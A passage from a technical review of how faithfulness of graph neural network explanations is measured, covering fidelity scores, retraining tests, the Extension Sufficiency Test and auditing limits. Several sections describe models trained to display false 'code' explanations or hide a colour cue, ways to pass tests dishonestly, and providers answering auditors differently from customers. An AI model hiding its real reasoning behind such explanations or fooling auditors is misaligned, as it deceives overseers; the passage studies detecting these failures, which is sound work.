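| RFid+ (high is good) | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| RFid− (low is good) | 0.303 | 0.352 |

The wrong explanation does better on both usual scores. The accepted one does badly on Fid− because the predicted probability drops by 0.627 when the model receives only those few bonds, a fragment that looks nothing like a molecule.

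The paper's remedy, robust fidelity, changes much less of the graph. RFid+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁. RFid− keeps the whole explanation, plus each edge of the complement with probability α₂. Both average over many random draws (50 in the paper). With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, they equal Fid+ and Fid−. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph never changes, so the input is never unfamiliar, but every explanation scores zero. The paper mostly uses α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, and with these values the accepted explanation scores slightly better.

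To test the scores, the researchers damaged ground-truth explanations by removing up to 90% of the right edges and adding up to 90% of the wrong ones. They checked whether each score got worse as the damage increased. The table shows the rank correlations between score and damage for a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN. The ideal is −1 for Fid+ and RFid+, and +1 for Fid− and RFid−.

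| Data set | Fid+ | RFid+ | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mutagenicity | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |

These are very good results for the robust scores. But on Tree-Grid with a different type of network, a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the correlation for RFid+ was +1.00, so the score rose steadily as the explanations got worse. The paper suggests that GIN generalises poorly when it labels single nodes, which is hard to reconcile with the network's 97% test accuracy on the same data. The network may instead not have used the whole grid, as in Müller and colleagues' example of a corner node. In that case, the score was right and the ground truth was wrong. The experiment cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

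The same doubt applies to the molecule above. The GCN predicted the same label from the "wrong" explanation alone, and removing that explanation lowered the probability by 0.697. We would also expect these results if the GCN, which was 81% accurate, really used those bonds.

The robust scores also depend on how much the tester removes. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for RFid+ had the wrong sign once α₁ rose above 0.2. When α₁ is low, most random draws can leave a small explanation intact. If the explanation is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group and α₁ is 0.1, 81% of the draws remove neither bond, so RFid+ will be low however much the model relies on them. This makes it risky to compare RFid+ between explanations of different sizes.

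An explanation that contains the whole graph still gets the best possible scores, which the paper calls an inherent limitation.

### Weighting, fine-tuning and noise

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, give unfamiliar graphs less weight. To compute their score, OAR, they keep the explanation fixed, alter the rest of the graph many times and measure how much the prediction changes. They also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses graphs and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs familiar graphs more accurately, so they weight each altered graph by one divided by its reconstruction error. A graph with an error of 0.1 counts four times as much as one with an error of 0.4.

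The weights depend on the quality of the autoencoder, and the GNN may still mishandle a graph that the autoencoder reconstructs well. For large data sets, Fang and colleagues offer SimOAR, a simplified version that is much faster but performs slightly worse. It drops the autoencoder and uses the rough rule that a graph becomes less familiar with every change. They judged both versions by how consistently each agreed with a gold-standard score.

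Zheng and colleagues instead train a copy of the model further on inputs with random parts missing, by default up to 10%, so that damaged inputs resemble its training data. They then score explanations by random removal, as in RFid, but never remove more than that share of the input. If an input has 100 parts and the explanation has 40, removing half of the explanation would take out 20 parts, so the 10% limit reduces this to 10. The training favors no explainer because it removes parts at random.

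Without the extra training, one image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.8% when 10% of the pixels were missing. The fine-tuned copy's accuracy stayed at 73.0%. To test the new score, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. In one experiment on images, the rank correlation between noise and score should have been −1. It was −0.60 for the new score, 0.20 for RFid+ and 0.81 for the ordinary Fid+, which mostly ranked the noisier explanations higher.

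On text, Fid− and Fid+ already worked almost perfectly, because the language models lost little accuracy when words were missing. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a model's robustness to missing inputs before choosing a score, which is sensible and takes little effort. However, they tested images, time series and text, but not graphs. Removing an edge can disrupt a model more than removing a pixel, because it also blocks messages from the nodes beyond it.

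The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the one being explained. Removing more input during training made the copy more robust, but it also made its predictions agree less with the original's. The score may therefore partly reflect properties that only the copy has.

The version of Fid+ proposed by Zheng and colleagues can also help estimate how large an explanation should be. They proved that, under idealised assumptions, the score rises as the explanation grows to include the most influential parts and eventually falls as it takes in less important ones. On images of digits that filled 10% to 25% of the frame, the turning points in the curves corresponded roughly to the size of the digit.

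Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trace part of the problem to the masks. Even when they masked graphs using ground-truth explanations, the GNN's internal representations shifted. Multiplying a message by a weight below 1 removes information and also shrinks the message, so a change in the prediction may come from the missing information or just from the shrinkage. For example, if an edge carries 20% of the total squared size of the messages in a layer, giving it a weight of 0.5 reduces that total by at least 15%. The paper also proves that the accumulated shrinkage grows at least in proportion to the number of layers.

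Their alternative replaces part of each message m with random noise:

m′ = √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Here ε has the same length as m but points in a random direction, and ρ is the share of the original message to keep. The average squared length of m′ equals the squared length of m for any ρ. For m = (3, 4), that average is 25, whereas multiplying m by 0.25 would reduce its squared length to about 1.6.

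NICE is an explainer, but the same problem affects the scores Fid− and Fid+, because deleting an edge amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Across eight data sets, NICE beat the best competing explainer by an average of 8.67% in recall and 7.57% in AUC. These figures measure agreement with known answers, so they don't establish that using noise gives a more accurate picture of the model. A message pointing in a random direction may also be unlike those the network was trained on.

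### Different changes, different verdicts

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa, Teso and Passerini, 2025) introduced two more scores, Suf and Nec. Suf measures sufficiency by replacing the part of the graph outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. Nec measures necessity by removing edges from the explanation.

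Swapping has the advantage that both parts come from real graphs, and the result is usually about as large as a real graph. But the tester has to decide how to join the two parts, and the new complement may contain evidence of its own. Suppose a model responds only to nitro groups, half the molecules have one, and an explainer always marks a single hydrogen atom. Each complement then includes any nitro group its molecule had, so swapping complements at random leaves about half of the predictions unchanged, even though the explanations are worthless.

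*Reconsidering Faithfulness* showed that an explanation can be highly faithful by one existing score and unfaithful by another, so the scores are not interchangeable. This can happen with a model that classifies a molecule as mutagenic whenever it has at least six carbon atoms. For 4-nitroaniline, which has exactly six, the right explanation is the carbon ring.

| Change to the molecule | Prediction if the explanation is the nitro group | Prediction if the explanation is the carbon ring |
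|---|---|---|
| delete all atoms outside the explanation | changes | stays |
| delete random bonds outside the explanation | stays | stays |
| swap the complement for one with ten carbons | stays | stays |
| delete all atoms in the explanation | stays | changes |
| delete random bonds in the explanation | stays | stays |

Deleting atoms identifies the right explanation, but deleting bonds doesn't. All six carbons remain in the graph when only bonds are deleted, so both explanations appear perfectly sufficient and completely unnecessary. The swap also fails, though it would have shown that the nitro group was the wrong explanation if the new complement had contained only three carbons.

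Deleting bonds might be the better test for a model that depends on how atoms are connected. The best change therefore depends on what the model uses, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Scores with the same name can also involve different changes. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* defines Fid+ by deleting the explanation's edges, while other implementations delete its nodes or blank out their features.

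### When only the whole graph is faithful

*Reconsidering Faithfulness* also proved that perfect faithfulness can be a bad goal for ordinary GNNs that are injective, meaning they never give two different graphs the same output. Strict sufficiency requires the output to stay exactly the same however the complement changes. In an injective network, any change to the complement changes the output, so the only strictly sufficient explanation is the whole graph, which has no complement.

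For example, an injective network might give 4-nitroaniline a probability of 0.950, and 0.951 after one carbon–hydrogen bond is removed. Removing any other bond would also change the probability, so a perfectly faithful explanation has to include every bond and gives the user no information.

It is reasonable to ignore small changes or to require only that the label stays the same, and most scores in practice do reward explanations for being nearly sufficient. But ignoring small changes means choosing a tolerance. The nitro group might pass on its own with a tolerance of 0.05 but need the ring as well with a tolerance of 0.01.

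This result may not hold for self-explaining GNNs, because their classifier receives only the selected part of the graph. If the unselected parts have a weight of exactly zero, and the extractor would select the same part after any change to the rest of the graph, such changes cannot affect the output. An explanation can then be strictly sufficient without being the whole graph. GSAT does not meet the first condition when its unselected nodes keep a weight of 0.3, and the second is hard to meet for any extractor that processes the whole graph.

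### Training a new model on what is left

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train a model on them. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a method for image classifiers, deletes the pixels that an explanation marks as important from the training images and trains a new model on the rest. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels contained information that the new model could not recover from the other pixels.

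Zheng and colleagues repeat the main objection to retraining from earlier work, that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the label. Suppose an explainer correctly removes the nitro group from every mutagenic molecule, leaving a ring carbon with one bond too few. The new model can learn to predict "mutagenic" from the missing bond, so its accuracy stays high and the correct explanation looks unimportant. Retraining is also slow, because each explainer needs its own model. Comparing two explainers on one set of images took 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 seconds with Zheng and colleagues' score.

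*GInX-Eval* applies this approach to GNNs but fine-tunes the existing network instead of training a new one. Its GInX score measures how informative the removed edges were, and its EdgeRank score measures whether an explainer ranked the edges correctly. In its experiments, many popular explainers, including gradient-based ones, marked edges that were no more informative than edges chosen at random.

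This result casts serious doubt on using those explainers to find important structures in the data, but it is less conclusive about faithfulness. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a data set had both a nitro group and a chlorine atom, harmless molecules had neither, and the original model used only the nitro group. After the nitro group's removal, a fine-tuned model could switch to chlorine and stay accurate. The nitro group would then score as badly as a random choice, despite being the correct explanation of the original model. *GInX-Eval* also reports that its results align with human evaluation, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

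In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use a three-step procedure that also trains new models, but tests them on a different kind of graph. They reason that an explanation which marks the true cause of a label should help a model when conditions change.

1. They train a GNN on one part of the data, such as the lightest quarter of the molecules, and run an explainer on it.
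2. They train a new GNN with a penalty that pushes the gradients for nodes outside the explanation towards zero, so that it relies mainly on the marked nodes.
3. They test both GNNs on the other parts of the data, such as heavier molecules.

The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage change in accuracy from the first GNN to the second. If accuracy on heavier molecules rises from 0.70 to 0.77, the score is 10%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models in a study of eight explainers, four types of GNN, two synthetic data sets and two sets of molecules.

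The score is meant to measure whether explanations find true causes, and Zhang and colleagues criticise fidelity scores for not doing so. But a score with that aim is unsuitable for an auditor checking whether an explanation is faithful to a particular model. For the model that counts carbon atoms, a faithful explanation marks the carbons. A new model trained to focus on carbons would probably do worse on heavier molecules, because most of them have at least six carbons whether or not they are mutagenic. The explanation would then get a low score even though it correctly exposed the fault. The score may still suit a chemist looking for the cause of mutagenicity.

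### How researchers checked the scores

Apart from the retraining tests, all these scores measure how a particular model responds to changes the tester chose. This is an advantage over comparison with known answers, which can be done without running the model. A large drop measured by Fid+ means that deleting part of the graph changed the model's output. Concluding that the model used that part on the original graph requires a further assumption, since the drop may come from unfamiliar input or weaker messages.

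Researchers therefore needed a way to check the scores. Before 2026 they had used two, according to Azzolin and colleagues. One was to test whether the scores agreed with ground-truth explanations. This is somewhat circular, because a model may not use the planted motif, and the scores were supposed to avoid that problem.

The other way was to make explanations progressively more random and test whether the scores fell, as Zheng and colleagues did with noise. This does not require known answers, but it assumes that the original explanation was good and that each addition of noise made it worse. It also tests only the order of the scores. A metric that gives 0.90 to the original, 0.89 to a half-random version and 0.88 to a fully random one has a perfect rank correlation, but an auditor with a single explanation would learn almost nothing from a score of 0.88.

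Random damage also differs from the failures that matter most. Noise scatters the marked edges across the graph, but a degenerate explanation follows a fixed pattern, and a plausible but unfaithful one marks exactly what an expert expects. A score can therefore detect scattered edges well and still miss both of these failures. Researchers could check this only by running the scores on models whose explanations they already knew to be false.

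## Experiments on models trained to give false explanations

In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues published a benchmark that checks faithfulness tests on explanations known to be false. They trained three self-explaining GNNs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) to predict labels accurately while giving a chosen explanation irrelevant to the label. A good test should reject nearly all of these explanations, but every established test they tried missed many of them on at least one data set.

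### How we know the explanations are false

On RBGV, where the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red, the models gave the green node as the explanation for one label and the violet node for the other. On the handwritten digits, they gave patches of background. On molecules, they gave hydrogen atoms for one label and carbon atoms for the other. On the sentences of SST2P, they gave a comma for one sentiment and a full stop for the other.

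The green and violet nodes carry no information about the label, yet the trained models were at least 99% accurate. The models must have used the red and blue nodes, but their explanations showed none of these. The same argument applies to the punctuation in SST2P. It is a little weaker for molecules, because the number and arrangement of the carbon atoms might be related to mutagenicity. Some of the marked carbons may therefore have contributed to the prediction, although the choice between carbon and hydrogen still worked as a code.

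Accuracy fell only slightly or rose, so nobody could have spotted the false explanations by looking for a drop in accuracy. On molecules, the three models scored between 77.5% and 79.6%, compared with 76.1% to 80.6% after ordinary training. On sentences, they lost between 0.3 and 2 percentage points. On digits, GSAT lost about one point, while SMGNN improved from 89.9% to 95.3% and DIR from 41.8% to 94.7%. Azzolin and colleagues take these gains as a sign that putting the label into the explanation can help a model learn.

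The models also displayed the explanations chosen for them, with an F1 score between the two above 92% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data set. The exception was SMGNN on SST2P, which scored 59%. The test sentences in SST2P are much shorter than the training sentences, and on validation sentences similar to the training ones, the score was 96.5%.

### Counting rejections

Most faithfulness tests measure an average change in probability, with no agreed threshold for rejecting an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues therefore made each test either accept or reject an explanation. A sufficiency test alters the complement up to 50 times and rejects the explanation if any altered graph gets a different prediction. With two labels, a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also counts as a different prediction, because it barely favours either label. A necessity test instead rejects an explanation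 when the prediction stays the same. The rejection ratio is the share of explanations that a test rejects.

The table gives the rejection ratios in percent. Each range covers the three models, and each model's figure is an average over five random seeds. CF is counterfactual fidelity, EST is Azzolin and colleagues' own test, and a dash means the explanation had no edges to remove.

| Test | RBGV | Digits | Molecules | SST2P |
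|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid+ | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Nec | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| CF | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Several of the older tests worked very well on digits but missed almost everything on RBGV, so an experiment on digits alone would have been misleading.

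Suf failed on RBGV because, in this experiment, the complement it swapped in always came from a graph with the same label. If the original has more red nodes than blue, so does the replacement. The extractor therefore finds a red majority again and selects the same node, so the prediction never changes and the explanation passes.

RFid− failed because it removes only edges, which doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. It may even have removed more edges than usual. Azzolin and colleagues describe removing each edge of the complement with probability 0.9, whereas the original score keeps each edge with that probability.

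The failures of Fid− are less regular. On RBGV, its rejection ratio had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between seeds, so the result depended heavily on which copy of the model was tested. A lone green or violet node always counts as a tie, and a tie always gets the same label. If the models had followed the colour code exactly, Fid− would therefore have rejected every explanation for one label and passed every explanation for the other. The actual ratios were lower, which suggests that the trained networks did not classify isolated nodes as the colour code would.

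### Why necessity tests cannot catch a code

Fid+ rejected only 4% to 5% of the false explanations on molecules. Its scores were between 0.69 and 0.79, so by this measure the hydrogen and carbon atoms were highly necessary.

The hydrogen atoms mattered only to the classifier, which used them as its signal for "mutagenic". Deleting them therefore changes the prediction, just as it would if hydrogen had been the real reason. The extractor predicted the label from other atoms, which Fid+ does not test separately.

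With the colour code, for example, removing the green node leaves the extractor with nothing to select, and the classifier gives both labels a probability of 0.5. The probability of the predicted label falls from about 1 to 0.5, so Fid+ should be about 0.5. The measured averages on RBGV were between 0.42 and 0.50. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the same will happen with any code on any two-label task, because a code is by construction something the classifier responds to.

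The green node passes both kinds of test, so combining them does not help. It passes Fid− because the model gives the green node alone the same label, and Fid+ because the classifier depends on it.

RFid+ and Nec rejected more than half of the false explanations on most of the models where they could run, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Both remove only a few edges, which often leaves an explanation largely intact, whether it is true or false. Azzolin and colleagues did not run the necessity tests on good explanations, so we don't know how many of those the tests would have rejected.

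In research on text models, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) called such codes "Trojan explanations" and noted that the formal definition of a faithful explanation at the time did not exclude them. If "faithful" only means that the classifier used the marked words, a comma is a faithful explanation. To exclude it, the definition has to cover the extractor too.

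### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Each of the older sufficiency tests makes one kind of change, and for each kind there are false explanations that survive it. Azzolin and colleagues' response was to allow every graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph. Let R be the explanation, G the input graph and f the whole model, including the extractor. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) is

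EST(R, G) = the largest value of d( f(G), f(G′) ) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

where d measures the distance between two predictions. With two labels, it can simply be the change in probability. A good explanation has an EST near 0. Fid− corresponds to trying just one of these graphs, the explanation by itself. RFid− tries only graphs that keep all the nodes.

There are far too many such graphs to try them all, so the practical version samples them at random:

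1. Give every node a random number between 0 and 1, but give the nodes of the explanation a 1.
2. Keep the nodes whose number is at least 0.5, together with the edges between them.
3. Do the same with the remaining edges, again protecting those of the explanation.
4. Run the whole model on the result and record how far the prediction moved.
5. Repeat this a fixed number of times (50 in the benchmark) and return the largest change.

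Step 4 can detect a code because it runs the whole model. The extractor has to process the altered graph from the beginning, so it may select something else if the graph no longer contains the nodes it relies on but leaves out of the explanation.

It also matters that EST returns the largest change, because most of the older scores average over the altered graphs, which hides rare changes. If the prediction flips completely in one draw out of 50 and doesn't change in the rest, EST returns 1, but the average change is 0.02, which looks excellent.

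### A worked example

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it helps explain why EST caught only about half of the false explanations on RBGV. For a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, a model that follows the colour code exactly predicts "negative" and displays the green node.

Fid− runs the model on the green node alone, which counts as a tie, so the prediction is still "negative" and the explanation passes.

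EST keeps each red and blue node with a probability of one half. On average, 30 red and 20 blue nodes remain, and the label is still negative. It flips only if more blue than red nodes remain, which has a probability of about 1.8%. (The number of blue nodes kept plus the number of red nodes removed behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, and it must be at least 61.) If the violet node is missing from such a draw, the classifier gets no signal and its prediction becomes uncertain, which also counts as a change. Removing edges makes no difference because this model only counts nodes.

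The probability that at least one of 50 draws flips the label is 1 − 0.9824^50, or about 59%. The table shows this probability for other graphs with 100 coloured nodes.

| Red and blue nodes | One draw flips the label | At least one of 50 draws does | At least one of 1,000 draws does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 38% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 55 and 45 | 14% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 1.8% | 59% | almost 100% |
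| 65 and 35 | 0.09% | 4% | 59% |
| 80 and 20 | about 1 in 7 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 |

So EST detects the code in close graphs but misses it in lopsided ones, even though the explanation is equally false in both. A data set that mixes the two will have a rejection ratio in between, and the reported ratios were 48% to 49%.

More draws help, but slowly. When Azzolin and colleagues increased the number of draws for GSAT on RBGV, EST's rejection ratio rose to about 65%, while the other tests either didn't improve or levelled off around 17%. The table suggests that the gain was modest because twenty times as many draws only move the 59% mark from a 60/40 majority to a 65/35 majority.

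### What EST guarantees in theory

Azzolin and colleagues' Theorem 3 relates the three formal standards for explanations to an ideal version of EST, which tests every possible G′ and checks only whether the label changes.

A prime implicant explanation always passes, because by definition every graph between R and G gets the same label. If R gets a different label from G, the explanation always fails, because R is one of the graphs tried.

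If a minimal explanation R passes, every graph between R and G gets the same label, and no smaller subgraph gets that label because R is minimal. R is then a prime implicant, so a minimal explanation that isn't a prime implicant must fail. The green node is one such explanation, since adding the 40 blue nodes to it changes the label.

The theorem states that EST marks minimal explanations as unfaithful, which is slightly too broad. In tasks such as detecting a nitro group, a minimal explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime implicant, so EST correctly does not mark it as unfaithful.

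The bigger gap is between the ideal test and the practical one. The example above has 101 nodes besides the green one, so there are about 2.5 × 10^30 ways to choose which to keep. Fifty random draws will almost never include the explanation by itself, but the proof for non-label-preserving explanations depends on testing that case.

Fid− can therefore catch a false explanation that the sampled EST misses. In a graph with 80 blue and 20 red nodes, the code displays the violet node as the explanation. That node alone produces a tie, so the model no longer predicts "positive" and Fid− rejects the explanation, whereas EST with 50 random draws would almost certainly accept it. A tester can fix this by adding the explanation by itself to the list of graphs, which takes one extra run of the model.

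### Good explanations as a control

Azzolin and colleagues also trained a set of models whose explanations contain everything relevant to the task, because a test that rejected every explanation would otherwise score highest on the benchmark. On RBGV, these explanations contained all the red nodes for negative graphs and all the blue nodes for positive ones. On the digits, they contained the digit and the patches next to it. The rejection ratios for these models, again in percent, should be close to zero.

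| Test | RBGV | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 1 | 1–22 |
| RFid− | 0–1 | 1–15 |
| Suf | 76–93 | 35–86 |
| CF | 13–57 | 7–93 |
| EST | 1 | 1–7 |

EST did well, and Fid− and RFid− generally did too. Suf did very poorly. On RBGV, it rejected at most 3% of the false explanations and at least 76% of the good ones, which is worse than chance.

Still, there is a reason Suf rejects them. Suppose a graph has 30 red and 20 blue nodes and the explanation is all 30 red ones. Deleting blue nodes can't change the label. But Suf may replace the blue nodes with the complement of the explanation in another graph, one with 60 red and 40 blue nodes. The red nodes there also belong to the explanation, so only the blue ones move across. The new graph has 30 red and 40 blue nodes, and its label is positive. The red nodes guarantee the label when blue nodes are removed but not when they are added, so whether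 the red nodes are "sufficient" depends on which kind of change one has in mind. Few users of a sufficiency score will have thought about this.

The control also makes some of the other results look less impressive. Suf rejected 99% of the false explanations on digits, but it also rejected up to 86% of the good ones. CF has a similar problem with two of the three models. EST rejected 100% of the false explanations and at most 7% of the good ones, which is evidence that it can tell them apart.

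There is no such control for molecules or sentences, because nobody knows exactly what a model needs to classify them. EST's rejection ratio of 94% to 97% on molecules could therefore include an unknown number of false alarms that would have occurred with any explanation.

EST is much better at exposing a model that regularly gives false explanations than at confirming that a particular explanation is good. On RBGV, it rejected about 48% of the false explanations and 1% of the good ones. If an auditor received equal numbers of each, about a third of those that passed would be false. But if the auditor tested 20 explanations from a model that used the colour code, the probability that all 20 would pass is about two in a million, assuming that the results are independent.

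### A colour cue behind a plausible explanation

Azzolin and colleagues also tested explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They coloured two corner patches in each image of a digit, using a different colour for each of the ten digits. The colours stand in for a protected attribute such as gender. They then trained SMGNN and GSAT to give the digit and its surroundings as the explanation, and never the coloured patches.

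Both models did so almost perfectly. Their accuracy and their F1 score against the expected explanation were both above 99%. Judged by the usual comparison with known answers, these explanations would be among the best in the literature.

Two changes to the images showed what the models really depended on.

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy with another digit's colours | Accuracy with the digit blacked out |
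|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 100.0% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| GSAT | 99.9% | 3.4% | 8.7% |

With the wrong colours, the models were wrong nearly every time, whereas guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Azzolin and colleagues show examples in which changing only the colours switched GSAT's prediction for an image from one digit to another. Without a visible digit, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The models therefore needed both the colours and the digit, but the explanation included only one of them.

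RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's, because removing edges leaves the coloured patches in place. Fid− rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 45% of GSAT's, while EST rejected 51% and 54%. EST had no clear advantage over Fid−, and the SMGNN results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for both tests.

EST missed many of the false explanations because, for about half of the images, the prediction stayed the same even when both coloured patches were removed. Each random draw removes both patches with a probability of one quarter, so 50 draws almost always include some graphs without any colour. The digit was apparently enough when the colours were missing, although the wrong colours could override it.

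This is a limit of sufficiency tests in general. EST only deletes information, so if a model uses two cues and either is enough without the other, an explanation that shows one and hides the other can pass however many draws there are. An auditor who suspects that a model uses a particular attribute should therefore change the attribute's value as well as delete it. Swapping the colours exposed both models almost completely, but it required knowing beforehand that the colours were the attribute to change.

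### Unfamiliar graphs, sampling and redundancy

EST can also reject a perfectly faithful explanation, because the altered graphs may be out of distribution. This hardly matters for RBGV, where a graph with half its nodes missing is just a smaller graph of the same kind, but it matters a great deal for molecules. Suppose the explanation of 4-nitroaniline is the nitro group. On average, six or seven of the other 13 atoms survive a draw. A bond between two of these 13 atoms survives only if both atoms and then the bond itself do, which has a probability of 1/8. On average, fewer than two of the 14 bonds outside the explanation are left. The model then has to classify a nitro group surrounded by loose atoms, and an unexpected answer may be weak evidence of how it treats real molecules.

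Azzolin and colleagues accept this. They argue that a tester without access to the model or its training data cannot tell whether a prediction changed because the graph was strange or because it lacked something the model uses. They prefer a test that sometimes rejects good explanations to one that sometimes accepts false ones. This is sensible for an audit, where a rejection leads to further questions, but less so for choosing between two explainers, since one could win merely because the graphs left over from its explanations happen to look more natural.

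EST also takes more computation than Fid−. Checking 1,000 explanations with 50 draws each takes 50,000 runs of the model, compared with 1,000 for Fid−. Extra draws become less useful as their number grows, because some repeat earlier ones. Azzolin and colleagues leave better sampling strategies to future work.

One option is to vary the share of nodes that each draw keeps. In the example with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, keeping only a tenth of the nodes would raise the chance of a flip from 1.8% to about 20%, because small samples vary more. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance would rise to about 1%, and 50 draws would detect the code about 43% of the time instead of almost never. However, the remaining graphs would differ even more from those the model was trained on.

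EST cannot detect redundancy, however many samples it uses. If 40 red nodes guarantee the label, so do those 40 nodes plus the green node, the violet node and every blue node. Adding parts to an explanation can never make the ideal EST worse, because fewer graphs are left to try. The whole graph therefore gets a perfect score, as it does with the older sufficiency tests. Even the good explanations in the control experiment were redundant, since they included all 60 red nodes in a case where 40 would do. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In practice, a low EST is weak evidence that an explanation is good unless the explanation is also small.

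It also gives anyone an easy way to pass the test dishonestly. EVAL-X, a 2021 method that uses an independent classifier to expose codes in text, stopped working once people aimed to pass it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found that explanations made of words that tend to go with the predicted label passed at every length tested, from 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Making them required only the model's predictions. Nobody seems to have tried anything comparable against EST yet. The models in the benchmark learned to display particular explanations, not to evade a particular test, so the benchmark's results may overstate how often a provider who knows which test is coming would be caught.

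### What an outside auditor can establish

EST requires someone who can run the model on altered graphs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor with less access, who receives a random sample of inputs with the model's predictions and explanations. Job applicants who pooled their rejection letters from a company would be in this position.

In their framework, an explanation of an input consists of a region around that input and a simple rule that should imitate the model within the region. The auditor can check the rule only against other sampled inputs that fall in the same region. The central quantity is therefore λ, the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for any auditing method there are a model and an explainer for which it needs roughly 1/λ inputs or more. They also gave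 a method that succeeds with a number of inputs on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is the error rate above which a rule counts as bad, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the margins of error the auditor will accept. If λ is 0.01 and the other three are 0.1, this comes to about a million inputs.

A λ of 0.01 may be optimistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied explanations that apply a linear rule inside a ball, using a data set of points on three nested spheres in d dimensions. When the point being explained is on the outermost sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 101 dimensions, that fraction is about 2 × 10^−48, so the auditor will almost certainly never see a second point in the same ball.

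These are worst-case results about points in continuous space and do not carry over directly to subgraphs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) is a closer match, because it treats an explanation as a property that other inputs may share. Suppose the explanation for labelling an image "savannah" is that it "contains a zebra". The consistency measure checks whether other images with the same explanation get the same label. The sufficiency measure checks whether every image with a zebra gets that label, including images with a different explanation.

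On RBGV, the colour code scores perfectly on consistency, because all graphs explained by the green node get the same label, but poorly on sufficiency. Every graph contains a green node, including those with the other label, so if the labels are evenly split, the green node's sufficiency is only 50%. An auditor could discover this from ordinary graphs without altering them, and the check would work just as well for a graph with 80 red and 20 blue nodes, where EST can barely detect the false explanation.

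The check has its own weaknesses. It would also reject 40 red nodes as an explanation, because another graph might contain 45 red nodes and 50 blue ones. If explanations are large and distinctive, there may be no other graph in the sample that contains them, which leaves nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that verification is impossible if explanations do not compress the data, as when every input has its own explanation. The check would also miss the hidden colour cue, because each digit in the original images always comes with its own colour, so every image that contains a seven also gets the label "seven".

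Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that a successful audit of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for trust, because explanations can match the model's behaviour and still mislead in other ways. They conclude that people who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, so an auditor needs more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. For a self-explaining GNN, access to the extractor would be especially valuable, because when the explanation is a code, the reasoning is hidden in the extractor.

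An auditor who can query the model has an intermediate level of access, which is useful only if the answers are genuine. A dishonest provider could answer an auditor's queries differently from a customer's, because graphs with half their nodes missing are easy to recognise. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a related problem among its simulated audits of classifiers and language models. A neural network acting as the auditor has to decide whether a developer reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The study varies how many of the model's hidden layers the auditor can see, how many queries it can make (from 1 to 1,400 per model for this task) and how large the auditing network is. Nobody has yet measured these trade-offs for GNN explanations.

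## Experiments that repeat the explanation

An auditor who has no known correct explanation to compare with can repeat an explanation and see whether it changes. Researchers have retrained the model from a different random starting point, given a self-explaining GNN its own explanation as a new input, and altered a few edges of the graph. In these experiments, explanations often change while predictions stay the same. A change reveals a fault only if the explanation should have stayed the same, and an explanation that never changes can also be false.

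### Ten copies of the same model

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. For their 2025 paper on redundancy, Tai and colleagues trained self-explaining GNNs ten times each with different seeds. They used BA-2Motifs, Mutagenicity and two more sets of molecules, Benzene and 3MR, where the label depends on whether a molecule contains a particular kind of ring. They report that the explanations can vary significantly between copies, and attribute this to the surplus edges.

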